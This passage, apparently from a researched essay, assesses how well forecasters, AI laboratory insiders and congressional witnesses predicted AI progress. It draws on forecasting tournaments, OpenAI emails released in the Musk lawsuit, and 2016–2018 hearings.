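AI reached gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and almost no one who had recorded a numerical forecast came close. After the Minerva result, Lifland moved his median date for AI gold from 2047 to 2033, which was still eight years late. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records a disagreement between the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky, the more bullish of the two, had given AI a 16% chance of gold by 2025. Christiano gave 4% to a related claim, that an AI would solve the contest's hardest problem.

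The superforecasters and the experts were too pessimistic about AI but, in the same months, too optimistic about clean energy. The superforecasters' caution about AI therefore did not come from a general doubt about technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did.

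### Spending, the public sample and simple rules

The tournament's spending forecasts were its closest test of whether participants believed in scaling, because someone who thinks that larger training runs reliably produce better models should expect companies to pay for them. Planned Obsolescence reports that experts and superforecasters both predicted that the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost only about $100 million to $180 million. The experts' initial forecast was much higher, and they made it less accurate by lowering it after discussion with the superforecasters. Within a year of the tournament, actual spending had exceeded the participants' forecast for 2024.

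Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The institute had also put some of the questions to members of the public, all college graduates and mostly from the United Kingdom and the United States. They did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about level with the bottom 3% of participants. This score covers climate, weapons and disease as well as AI, so it shows that educated people were poor forecasters in general, but not whether they expected less from AI than the specialists did.

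Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. Philip Tetlock, one of the tournament's researchers, had similarly found in an earlier study that political experts did worse than crude extrapolation.

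According to the institute, simple rules did well because many of the 38 questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Their success is therefore weak evidence that modern AI was easy to foresee. On MATH, predicting no change would have failed badly. The result of extending the trend would have depended on the starting date, because the line from January 2021 to early June 2022 was flat and the line to the end of June was nearly vertical.

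Forecasts for later decades differed much more than those for the next two years. The median date for "advanced AI" was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among the AI experts, only nine of whom answered. The superforecasters' answers also varied with the wording of the question, as researchers' answers did in the surveys. In a final questionnaire, the superforecasters gave a 13% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070, defined as cheap AI that fully substitutes for human labour or transforms society as deeply.

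The institute found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk, so such disagreements can't be settled by trusting whoever did best on the short-range questions. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, add that the participants most worried about AI in 2022 made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next couple of years.

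### The Metaculus questions

An older set of forecasts had more mixed results. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts into one. The deadlines ranged from six months to more than six years away, and there were cash prizes. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

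The forecasts showed no bias overall, but they did when sorted by subject. Forecasters underestimated scores on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the value of technology companies, but not by more than chance could explain. On their face, these results suggest that AI passed tests sooner than expected while the world around it changed more slowly than expected.

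Prieto doubted that the pattern was so clear. Some of the computing questions concerned the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations rather than AI. Others concerned the price of graphics chips, which rose because of supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners. The number of papers in a six-month window depends partly on when conferences set their deadlines. The benchmark result is more reliable, and Prieto was about 80% confident that it reflected a real bias up to then.

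Prieto measured accuracy with a logarithmic score, which compares each forecast with one that spreads probability evenly over the whole range. A forecast scores 0 if it gives the true value the same probability as the even spread, 1 if it gives twice as much, 2 if it gives four times as much, and so on. The average for the AI questions was 0.70, or about 1.6 times as much probability as the even spread. The average for all of Metaculus's numerical questions was 2.17, or about 4.5 times as much.

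Peter Mühlbacher, who worked for Metaculus, thought the comparison unfair because many of the AI questions closed more than a year before their answers were known, which is unusual on the site. He also objected to Prieto's remark that only about 70% of the forecasts beat even spreading. A forecaster who gives each total of two dice its exact probability beats even spreading only when the total is between 5 and 9, which happens two times in three, so a share of 70% is no sign of poor forecasting. Prieto agreed about the dice but replied that even spreading was the best simple alternative for these questions.

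Before the Hypermind results, Metaculus's record gave no reason to expect faster progress than forecasters predicted. A July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions found weak evidence that forecasters had slightly overestimated progress. Prieto found no bias in a smaller tournament, held around the end of 2019, that included top forecasters and AI safety experts. A clear pattern of underestimating benchmark progress emerged only with the language models of 2022 and 2023.

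### Whether forecasters improved

Some forecasts improved within weeks. In July 2022, after Minerva's release, Steinhardt spent an hour with his research group listing possible sources of progress, then published his own forecasts for June 2023. The result on MATH was 69.6%, his 41st percentile, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a lower score. On MMLU, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, his 66th percentile. Both results were close to the middle of his expectations. The Metaculus crowd made similar forecasts on the same day and did slightly better.

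Steinhardt's reasoning also holds up fairly well. For MMLU, he expected general improvements to language models, mainly from scale, to matter more than anything aimed at the test, and they did. For MATH, he added up possible gains from better ways of combining answers, more training on mathematics and better prompts. He later admitted forgetting that the next models would also train on more data. As he says himself, two results cannot establish anyone's skill. But he and the Metaculus users made these forecasts four months before ChatGPT was released. That same summer, hundreds of researchers answering a survey estimated that some of the things ChatGPT would do were five or ten years away.

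Hypermind's forecasters did not learn as quickly. When Steinhardt published his numbers in July 2022, their median second-round forecast for MMLU was 72.5%. He thought this was too low, because he had calculated that combining the strengths of two existing models, Chinchilla and Minerva, would already give 74.2%. The forecasters had another month to revise their forecasts before the round closed in mid-August, but the actual MMLU result of 86.4% was still far outside their final range. The MATH result fell within their final range for that benchmark.

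The best later evidence is a survey by the newsletter publisher AI Digest. Around the end of 2024, 421 people made forecasts for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later published the scoring. The median benchmark forecasts were much closer to the actual results than the 2021 forecasts had been.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
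| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Computer security competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Everyday tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The largest miss was 20 points, on Cybench, compared with 38 on MATH in 2022. Based on some participants' reasons, Epoch AI suspects that forecasters did not extend the existing trend and expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. Forecasters were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, which almost never happened with language benchmarks in 2021 and 2022.

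The comparison makes the newer forecasters look slightly better than they were. OpenAI's o3 model had raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% around the time they were answering, so for those who knew about it, much of the year's unexpected progress had already happened. The two groups also had different backgrounds. Most of the newer forecasters had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, nearly three-quarters claimed some experience in AI, and half expected human-level AI by 2030, while the Hypermind participants were mostly generalists. The better scores may therefore show that forecasters learned from 2022, or that a more bullish group was answering in a period that favored bullish forecasts. Within the newer group, though, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later, which is some evidence against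 the idea that bullishness alone produced the good scores.

Their forecasts on questions other than benchmarks were much less accurate. They expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but many of them assumed that revenue would double or triple, which would have produced at most about $19 billion even from the correct figure. They also expected the share of Americans who name computers and advancing technology as the country's most important problem to rise from about 0.4% to 2%, but it rose only to about 0.6%.

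## Emails and other internal records from AI laboratories

Leaders of AI laboratories made predictions in emails to donors and to one another, and a lawsuit has since made some of those emails public. Nearly all of the public emails concern OpenAI. The most useful ones date from 2016 to 2018, before GPT-2, when the writers had little reason to think that strangers would read them. If insiders foresaw the advance, their predictions in these emails should be more confident than any made by outsiders at the time.

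### How the emails became public

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and left its board in February 2018. In 2024 he sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing them of abandoning the nonprofit mission. OpenAI (2024) replied in March with a post that quoted a few emails to show that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit company. Court filings revealed more of the emails later that year. In December, OpenAI (2024) published a longer selection, including the full text of several messages from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who led much of its research.

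In early 2026 GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reviewed more than 200 documents from the case, including internal emails from Microsoft, which Musk had also sued. More exhibits came out at the trial, which opened in Oakland that April and ended when the jury found that Musk had sued too late. According to PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case*, neither the judge nor the jury ruled on whether his claims were right, and he planned to appeal.

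The published copies of these emails do not always match. In September 2017 Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote to Musk and Altman about who would control the company. In the court's copy, which appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, they had been considering a final commitment "given the non-solicit agreement". OpenAI's copy has "(even the non-solicit agreement)". OpenAI's copy also has Altman replying at 2:17 that afternoon, the same time as Musk's angry reply, but the court's copy has him replying the next morning. These differences do not affect what anyone predicted about AI, but they are a reason to compare copies before relying on a single word or time.

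### How Sutskever changed his mind about computers

In February 2016 Musk told Sutskever he was surprised that the field was taking so long to "figure out concepts". He thought DeepMind's chance of creating what he called a deep mind would probably pass 10% within two or three years. Sutskever answered that several other problems remained, that "we're also doing pretty badly with language right now", and that nobody could build AI yet because the field lacked key ideas. He could not tell whether computers might also be too slow. He wrote that large clusters of machines were worth having but "play a less important role" than the talented people who produce ideas.

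By June 2017 Sutskever had reversed the order. He wrote to Musk and Brockman that "95% of progress comes from the ability to run big experiments quickly." He argued that a laboratory can use a cluster either to run many experiments side by side or to run one large experiment fast. Until recently only the first had been practical, so Google's only advantage over a university was that it could try more things at once. Then several groups worked out how to use hundreds of graphics chips for a single experiment. An experiment could now be 100 times larger than one machine could handle and still finish in about the same time. Sutskever concluded that the smallest cluster a laboratory needed to compete had grown by a factor of 10 to 100.

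He developed the argument in a longer email on 12 July 2017, writing that breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. In his view, researchers lose track of what they were testing when an experiment takes longer, and use a bigger model when it takes less time. He concluded that hardware speed limits which ideas anyone can discover. He compared AI to physics, where cleverness cannot make up for a particle accelerator that is too small. OpenAI had 600 graphics chips at the time, and he estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, had around 100,000.

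In the same email, Sutskever listed several key ideas that were still needed in addition to scale, such as how a system could apply what it knows about one thing to learn another, or cope with situations unlike its training. In 2016 he had thought such ideas came from exceptional people, but in 2017 he thought ordinary experimentation would produce them once computers were fast enough.

In a March 2024 post, OpenAI wrote that it had realized in early 2017 that it would need "billions of dollars per year". The emails support the date but not the amount. In July 2017 Sutskever asked for at most $12 million of new hardware, plus $5 million to $6 million in running costs, and thought that under $10 billion of hardware would be enough for AGI. Musk did use the phrase "billions per year", but in an email from December 2018.

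### The forecasts of July 2017

Sutskever's July email also contains an unusual number of dated predictions.

| Prediction | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples "completely" solved | August 2017 | Still unsolved in 2022 |
| Robotics "completely solved" | July 2020 | Not solved by then, or by the end of 2022 |
| AI solves a long-standing unproven theorem | July 2020 | AI systems were doing this by 2026 |
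| AI consistently wins programming contests | July 2020 | About median human level in 2022, ahead of every human team at a world final in 2025 |
| Convincing chatbots | July 2020 | GPT-3 in May 2020, ChatGPT in November 2022 |
| Deep learning hardware ten times faster each year | 2021 or 2022 | About eight times faster in five years, for Nvidia's leading chips |
| Overnight experiments with a chance of producing AGI | July 2021 at the earliest | No AGI |
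| Discovery of the right algorithm for AGI | 2023 to 2025 | No AGI by the end of 2025 |
| AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware | No date | Undecided |

The clearest failure was the one with the shortest deadline. OpenAI was working on a defence for photographs against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model. Five years later, the best program in the Hypermind contest still misclassified a third of such pictures, even though the images were an easier set.

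OpenAI's robotics work also fell behind its forecasts. In June 2017 Sutskever promised that within six months a robot hand would solve a Rubik's cube, spin a pen or rotate a pair of Chinese exercise balls. Eighteen months later Altman was still listing all three as demonstrations for the following quarter. The hand solved a cube in October 2019, but it failed most of the time when the cube was thoroughly scrambled. OpenAI later closed its robotics team.

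In his prediction about theorems, Sutskever presumably meant a system that learns, because William McCune's program EQP had already proved the Robbins conjecture in 1996, after it had been open for about sixty years. Learning systems took until the mid-2020s to do something similar. The programming forecast was about five years too early. DeepMind's AlphaCode performed like a median competitor in February 2022. In 2025 an OpenAI system solved all twelve problems at the world finals of the main university contest, one more than the best human team.

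Sutskever was closest to right about chatbots. GPT-3 appeared two months before the deadline and could hold a conversation if a user set it up well, while ChatGPT came out a little over two years after the deadline. He also correctly predicted that no program would pass the Turing test by the deadline.

In his hardware forecast, Sutskever mixed up growth in chip speed with growth in training compute. His tenfold figure matches the past growth in training compute that OpenAI published ten months later in *AI and compute*. Clearer Thinking credits Danny Hernandez, an early OpenAI researcher, with helping to measure it. Sutskever expected faster chips alone to supply that growth, but most of it came from developers using more chips.

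The AGI forecast is the hardest to judge. An "actual chance" could mean 2% or 40%, and "as little as four years" sets only an earliest date. Adding those four years to the two to four Sutskever allowed for finding the algorithm gives 2023 to 2025. In an early 2026 interview with Patel, *We are near the end of the exponential*, Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and now runs Anthropic, still put "a country of geniuses in a data center" a few years away. So Sutskever was too early. But researchers surveyed in 2016 gave 2061 for machines that beat people at every task. Assuming the two targets are roughly the same, Sutskever's forecast will prove closer than the survey's if the real date falls before about 2043.

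Sutskever's $10 billion estimate of the cost of building AGI has not been confirmed or refuted either. OpenAI has since committed to spending $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud, according to GeekWire, but much of that pays for running models for customers, which his estimate did not cover.

### What they expected to scale

The email was right about the importance of compute but wrong about how OpenAI would use it. Sutskever thought researchers would find the algorithm by experimenting "in a competitive multiagent simulation", a virtual world in which programs compete. His June update has a section headed "Self play as a key path to AGI". In self-play, a program trains against copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does and remain challenging. A game with simple rules can have very complicated winning strategies, which Sutskever described as getting "something out of nothing".

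This belief was reasonable in 2017. DeepMind had used self-play to train AlphaGo, and OpenAI was applying it to the video game Dota 2. In June Sutskever predicted that OpenAI would master the one-on-one version within a month. OpenAI's bot beat the world's best players on 11 August, about a month later than he predicted. Self-play also needs no human data, whereas developers of language models later became seriously worried about the supply of text.

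Brockman had the same expectation. In January 2018 he told Musk that OpenAI had a "credible path", meaning self-play, and that Dota and AlphaGo had validated it. His list of the field's main breakthroughs of the previous five years included image generators, speech synthesis and machine translation, but not the Transformer, which was then seven months old. He also wrote that OpenAI was on course to solve safety "at least in broad strokes" within three years, which it did not do. He testified before Congress in June 2018.

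Dota also seems to have shortened people's timelines. In April 2018 Shivon Zilis, who kept Musk informed about OpenAI, reported after a conversation with Altman that the program's rapid improvement was making people inside the company worry that AGI would come sooner than they had thought. She was relaying Altman's account of what others thought, but she wrote it down at the time, two months before OpenAI released GPT-1.

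Even in December 2018, Altman listed language third in his update to Musk, after Dota and the robot hand. He wrote that OpenAI was "making fast progress on language" and hoped to have short stories and "a good dialogue bot" the following year. GPT-2, which could write rudimentary short stories, came out two months later. Nine days after the update, Musk put OpenAI's chance of being relevant compared with DeepMind and Google at "0%. Not 1%", unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. Microsoft invested $1 billion seven months later, which was surely a dramatic change in resources, so his forecast was never tested.

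OpenAI had been describing the same research agenda in public. In a July 2017 interview, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), Amodei said that OpenAI and DeepMind were very similar because both focused on reinforcement learning across many environments. He was sure that AGI would come eventually but gave no date, and said "we don't know very much" about its consequences. Nine days before the interview appeared, Sutskever wrote privately that computers could be fast enough for AGI in as little as four years, and that finding the right algorithm would take two to four more. His private estimate was bolder than Amodei's public remarks, which is consistent with insiders knowing more than they said, but the two men may simply have disagreed.

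The boldest statement about compute came from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had left for Tesla. He wrote to Musk in January 2018 that computing power would be "necessary (and possibly even sufficient) to reach AGI", and pointed out that the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s. This is close to what people later called the scaling hypothesis, and he wrote it two years before OpenAI published its scaling laws. But he was arguing that OpenAI could not afford to compete with Google and should attach itself to Tesla, his employer.

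### The "Big Blob of Compute"

People often cite a memo by Amodei as the earliest statement of the scaling hypothesis inside a laboratory. The evidence for the memo is weaker than the evidence for the emails, because the public knows its contents mainly from Amodei's recollections.

In the 2026 interview he told Patel that he had held the same view "all the way back in 2017", when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He remembers arguing in it that clever new methods matter very little. He thinks he listed seven things that do matter: the amount of compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, a goal that can keep improving the model at any scale, and two technical conditions that keep the arithmetic stable. By his account, the memo was general, covering robotics and game-playing as well as language.

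Amodei also said that GPT-1 "had just come out" when he wrote it. OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018, so either the year or the detail is wrong. He added that Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*, published in March 2019, came "a couple years later", which fits 2017 better than 2018. He may have been thinking of when his colleague Alec Radford was still working on GPT-1, which Amodei places in 2017.

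The memo's date matters because the evidence was changing. At the start of 2017, a general claim about scale would have been a bold extrapolation from speech recognition and games. By June 2018, Baidu's learning curves were public and OpenAI had published *AI and compute*, which Amodei co-wrote. A memo written that summer would still have been ahead of most of the field, but it would have described a trend that others could also see.

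Amodei has given other dates. In 2023 he told Patel, in *The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, that he had formed the view gradually between 2014 and 2017. He said it began at Baidu, where speech recognition networks kept improving as he enlarged them, and that GPT-1 convinced him about language. At the Council on Foreign Relations he said that he and his future co-founders were among the first to recognize scaling in 2019 and 2020. In the 2026 interview he recalled that when he "first saw the scaling back in 2019" he put the chance that it would lead to very advanced AI at about 50/50. These accounts are compatible if he suspected a general pattern by 2017 and saw it clearly in language models two years later. They do not fit the popular version, in which he was already certain in 2017.

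One document from the time supports the more modest version. In *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, the blogger jefftk (2017) published notes on a talk the two had in early July 2017. According to the notes, AGI might take a long time because it needed much more computing power or many new breakthroughs, or it might come soon if it needed only "extensions of what we have today and a lot of scaling". So Amodei took the scaling hypothesis seriously that summer, as one of several possibilities.

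Amodei told Patel that just before OpenAI started, Sutskever said to him, "The models, they just want to learn", and that hearing this showed him the pattern was general. A few months later, Sutskever told Musk in an email that large clusters mattered less than ideas. He could have held both opinions, since a network may learn readily and still need a design that nobody has thought of. But without the email, the anecdote would suggest that Sutskever believed in large computers about two years earlier than he did.

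Amodei acknowledges that he misjudged some things. After GPT-3, he thought further scaling would work but wondered whether adding reinforcement learning would be more efficient.

### What the writers and the litigants wanted

Private emails are not necessarily candid. Sutskever wrote his July 2017 forecasts to Musk, a major donor, in a message that asked for more than eight times as many graphics chips. Brockman linked forecasts to fundraising more openly. Under the heading "Fundraising", he told Musk in January 2018 that he and Sutskever could "convince reputable people that AGI can really happen in the next ≤10 years". Strictly, this is a claim about what potential donors would believe, though people quote it as a forecast of AGI by 2028.

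Still, fundraising alone does not explain why Sutskever listed the missing ideas, admitted in June that one project was "not where we want to be", or held to self-play when no donor was demanding it. He most likely believed the general argument and chose optimistic dates.

Brockman's private notes should contain less salesmanship. Fortune (2026) reports that the judge quoted them in January 2026 when she sent the case to trial. But the passages that have attracted attention are about money and control ("Financially, what will take me to $1B?") and contain little about what AI would be able to do. Their dates are also uncertain. Fortune dates the $1B remark to September 2017, while PC Gamer found it in an unattributed document from August and could only guess at the year of another note.

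The selection of documents is a larger problem. OpenAI published its emails to show that it needed far more money than a nonprofit could raise, so it had reason to choose messages about expensive computers. GeekWire describes the 2026 exhibits as a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims. The two sides were fighting over the company's legal structure, so neither had much reason to look for emails about language models, and their absence proves little. It is somewhat reassuring that OpenAI included Sutskever's 2016 message playing down large clusters, even though it did little to help the company's case.

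Redactions add to the gaps in these records. In Altman's December 2018 update, a blacked-out passage immediately follows his sentence about short stories and a dialogue bot. When the text resumes, he hopes to use "this unsupervised learning" to build models that can do hard things. The hidden lines may well contain the fullest statement of what OpenAI's leaders expected from language models just before GPT-2.

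Courtroom memories can be compared with emails from the time. Musk testified in April 2026 that Google had all the money, computers and talent when OpenAI began, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). His account agrees with the emails. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes Altman in 2015 hoping that "someone other than Google" would build AI first, and Musk in 2016 complaining that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

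### Microsoft and Google

Microsoft's executives are a useful comparison because OpenAI wanted their support, which gave them reason to look for weaknesses. In August 2017 Altman asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to support the Dota project with computing that would cost about $300 million at list prices, and promised "major new breakthroughs". Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn't impressed by OpenAI's early work* (2026) reproduces parts of the discussion that followed. Nadella could not tell what research OpenAI was doing, but had heard that Musk was telling everyone it was close to "some big AGI breakthroughs". Harry Shum, who ran Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI about a year earlier and had seen no immediate breakthrough of that kind.

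Microsoft turned the project down, and OpenAI took it to Google. Shum and his colleagues were right that AGI was not imminent and that Dota would not lead to it directly. But they, like OpenAI, were judging the Dota project, and nobody in the thread seems to have asked what the same computers might do with text. Jason Zander, another executive, worried that OpenAI would move to Amazon and produce "some big new innovation" there.

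Microsoft had changed its mind within two years. In June 2019 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" after examining how far Microsoft was behind Google in training models. Nadella forwarded the email to the finance chief to explain why he wanted to invest in OpenAI. Nadella testified that Gates wanted Microsoft to develop its own AI instead. He also testified that he and Scott chose OpenAI because they found its work on Transformers and large language models more promising than the alternatives. That reason comes from Nadella's later recollection, whereas Scott's email at the time was about fear of Google.

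By April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release, Nadella was worried about OpenAI. As Microsoft prepared to invest another $10 billion in the company, he wrote internally that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft, GeekWire reports. IBM had let Microsoft supply the software for its personal computers, and Microsoft later became the more powerful company. The comparison suggests that Nadella expected the technology to be worth a great deal, though it does not show what he thought about AGI.

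No comparable set of emails has come out of DeepMind or Google Brain. Scott's message about Google became public through the American antitrust case against Google, but it is a Microsoft document. The other information about Google in these records, including Sutskever's estimate of 100,000 graphics chips, comes from people who feared Google or wanted money to compete with it. This is a serious gap, because Google invented the Transformer and DeepMind trained Chinchilla. OpenAI's expectations can't be taken as typical of the field, because GPT-3's gains from size alone surprised most observers elsewhere, including Gwern. It is still unknown whether DeepMind's leaders in 2017 privately expected language models to lead or were as committed to games as OpenAI was.

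## What researchers told the United States Congress, 2016 to 2019

OpenAI's leaders testified to Congress in the same years that they wrote those emails. Hearing transcripts include legislators' questions as well as witnesses' statements, so they show which of the researchers' expectations legislators followed up on.

### The Senate hearing of 2016

On 30 November 2016 a Senate subcommittee held a hearing called "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence". A press release from Sen. Ted Cruz's office, *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, describes it as the first in Congress devoted solely to AI. Cruz, a Texas Republican, began by comparing AI's disruptive potential to that of the Industrial Revolution, according to *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"* (2016) from CRA, an association of computing researchers. He also worried about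 foreign competition, and Route Fifty (2016), a news site for state and local officials, quotes him as wanting the United States to "remain a global leader" while China and other countries invested.

Much of the testimony was about money and trained people. Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated that each AI programmer would bring a technology company an extra $5 million to $10 million, according to Engadget's *US lead on AI will shrink without more funding and education* (2016). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, wanted more government funding for basic research.

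In his written testimony, *Statement of Greg Brockman*, Brockman said AI was moving from narrow systems that do one thing very well to general ones that could handle many tasks. But he gave no date and reminded the senators that "advanced AI has seemed just around the corner for decades." He did not discuss the growth of computing power. Nine months earlier, Sutskever had privately told Musk that large computing clusters mattered less than talented people, so OpenAI's public and private views seem to have been consistent on this point.

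Brockman also asked the government to measure progress, so that officials and the public could tell real advances from hype. His example was the driverless-car races run by DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. In 2004 the best vehicle covered seven miles of a 150-mile desert course. Three years later, six of eleven teams finished a course through a mock city. He wanted more such contests, and he wanted the government to monitor the whole field, forecast its progress and predict when important applications would arrive.

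By the spring of 2018 OpenAI was using stronger language. Jack Clark, who ran its communications and strategy, told a House oversight subcommittee on 18 April that "we have a dramatic future ahead of us", and made measurement and forecasting one of his three subjects (Clark 2018, *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*). When members asked whether existing regulation was adequate, he called it a question of "existential importance to basically the world", according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. His answer was a strong claim about the stakes but did not address timing.

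### The hearing of 26 June 2018

Two months later, two subcommittees of the House science committee held a joint hearing on AGI itself. The committee's staff wrote in the hearing's charter that its purpose was to understand the difference between narrow and general intelligence and to examine research on the latter. Before any witness spoke, the chair, Virginia Republican Barbara Comstock, said, "As it turns out, we are decades away from realizing such AGI systems" (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). She added that her constituents cared more about cybersecurity, privacy and jobs.

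The next witness was Tim Persons, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress and advises it. He presented the GAO's recent assessment of AI and said general AI was "unlikely to be fully achieved for decades if at all". In the meantime, he wanted the government to encourage data-sharing, help develop standards, and let companies test new products under a regulator's supervision.

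Brockman disagreed. He defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and said it might be in reach "sooner than commonly expected". He argued that AI depends on data, computing power and algorithms, and that the first two were quickly becoming less of an obstacle. On data, he mentioned that one of OpenAI's recent networks had learned by reading 7,000 books. This was GPT-1, the first model in the series that led to ChatGPT, and OpenAI had released it that month. He gave it one sentence and spent longer on OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2, which OpenAI had announced the day before.

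He cited OpenAI's finding that the computing power used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold in six years. He compared this to a phone battery that lasts a day, then 800 years, and five years later 100 million years. The last figure assumes that the trend would continue unchanged until 2023, which he said OpenAI expected. That went further than OpenAI's publication from the month before, and growth turned out to be much slower.

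Brockman was much more careful about what the computing power would achieve. He said it was an open question whether that power, together with modest improvements in algorithms, would be enough for AGI, but "we can't confidently rule it out". In the longer written version, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, he wrote that it seemed unwise "to be too confident in either direction".

Fei-Fei Li, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory and had led the creation of the ImageNet collection of photographs, said almost nothing about timing. She argued for "human-centered AI", which would draw on fields such as neuroscience, assist workers rather than replace them, and take account of its effects on society. She testified on behalf of AI4ALL, a charity that introduces high-school students from underrepresented groups to AI research. When a member brought up diversity, she said her "doomsday scenario"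 would be to wake up twenty years later and find that the field still lacked it.

Jaime Carbonell of Carnegie Mellon, who had worked in AI for over forty years, missed the hearing because of a medical emergency, but the printed volume from the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology includes his statement. He regarded AGI as an aspiration that researchers would approach in small steps, such as getting software trained on cars to adapt to a small truck. He wrote that a few colleagues were "less patient" and had not yet achieved the breakthroughs they wanted. He thought it would take time and much more research to find out whether true AGI was possible.

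### What members took up

Twelve members each questioned the witnesses for about five minutes. Daniel Lipinski, an Illinois Democrat, noticed the disagreement and asked Brockman whether the GAO was missing something. Brockman said he did not know the report well enough to comment, and repeated the argument about computing power. He said that for the next five years "we're in a fog". Persons replied that many in the field were "mildly skeptical" about how soon general AI would come, because the problems were very complex and nobody had defined intelligence. Lipinski was short of time and interrupted him to ask about jobs.

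That was the hearing's only direct exchange about when AGI might arrive. Nobody challenged Brockman's expectation that the trend in computing power would continue, asked who would pay for it, or asked him for a probability.

Elizabeth Esty of Connecticut said that Brockman's figures made Moore's law, the traditional rate of improvement in computer chips, "look puny", and that general AI was the real issue. She then asked about diversity and ethics centres. Jerry McNerney of California asked whether Brockman had a model for measuring progress. Brockman said he did. He then described competitions and the agencies that might run them but did not name a quantity to track, so legislators had little to put in a bill based on his main recommendation.

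Representative Bill Foster of Illinois understood the argument best. He had used neural networks as a particle physicist in the 1990s, and had recently worked through part of a tutorial for TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software. He said the algorithms had changed little, but the difference in computing power was "breathtaking". He concluded that there would be a huge leap forward "even with no new brilliant ideas on algorithms", which is a modest version of the scaling hypothesis, stated two years before GPT-3. Foster also thought the change was coming faster than many people in politics understood, and he promised to ask the witnesses in writing for the best sources on its pace.

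None of the written questions in the printed record concerned timing or measurement. Foster's questions, to Carbonell and Persons, were about patents. Neal Dunn of Florida asked all four witnesses whether flawed humans could create a perfect consciousness, and how to prevent "psychopaths" like Norman, a program that MIT researchers had deliberately trained on disturbing images. Carbonell called Norman "a publicity stunt". Jacky Rosen of Nevada asked about technical education and biased data. Comstock asked which kind of research would best advance AGI, and how criminals or foreign states might use it in an attack.

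Jobs and education took up much more of the morning, and members tended to respond to what they heard about AGI by asking about employment. Randy Weber, a Texas Republican, asked how anyone could train workers if AI moved as fast as Brockman thought. He then asked the witnesses whether the new jobs would be "well worth the transformation", and all three agreed. The question was strange because Brockman defined AGI as technology that would do most valuable work better than people.

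### OpenAI in public and in private

Brockman's testimony was milder than what he and his colleagues had said earlier. Sutskever implied in a July 2017 email that AGI might arrive between 2023 and 2025. In January 2018, Brockman told Musk that reputable people could be persuaded that it might come within ten years. Five months later, he told Congress that it could not be ruled out.

The charitable explanation is that Brockman was being properly cautious. Sutskever was asking a donor for money, and one researcher's guess is not an organization's position. Sutskever also thought that several key ideas were missing, so the uncertainty in the testimony was real. Brockman gave Congress the same argument from computing power that Sutskever had made in private, about a year after Sutskever came to believe it. The five years of "fog" that Brockman described would end in mid-2023, when Sutskever's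 range of dates for AGI began. Brockman was more candid about safety in public than in private. In January he had told Musk that OpenAI was on course to solve the safety problem in broad strokes within three years, but he wrote to Congress that no one knew how hard it would be.

However, "we can't rule it out" could describe a 1% chance or a 40% chance. Someone who had read the emails would have leaned toward the higher number, but the members had no way of knowing that. Brockman could have answered Lipinski's question by saying that some of his colleagues thought AGI was possible within a few years. Instead he said that the growth in computing "doesn't mean that it's going to happen soon".

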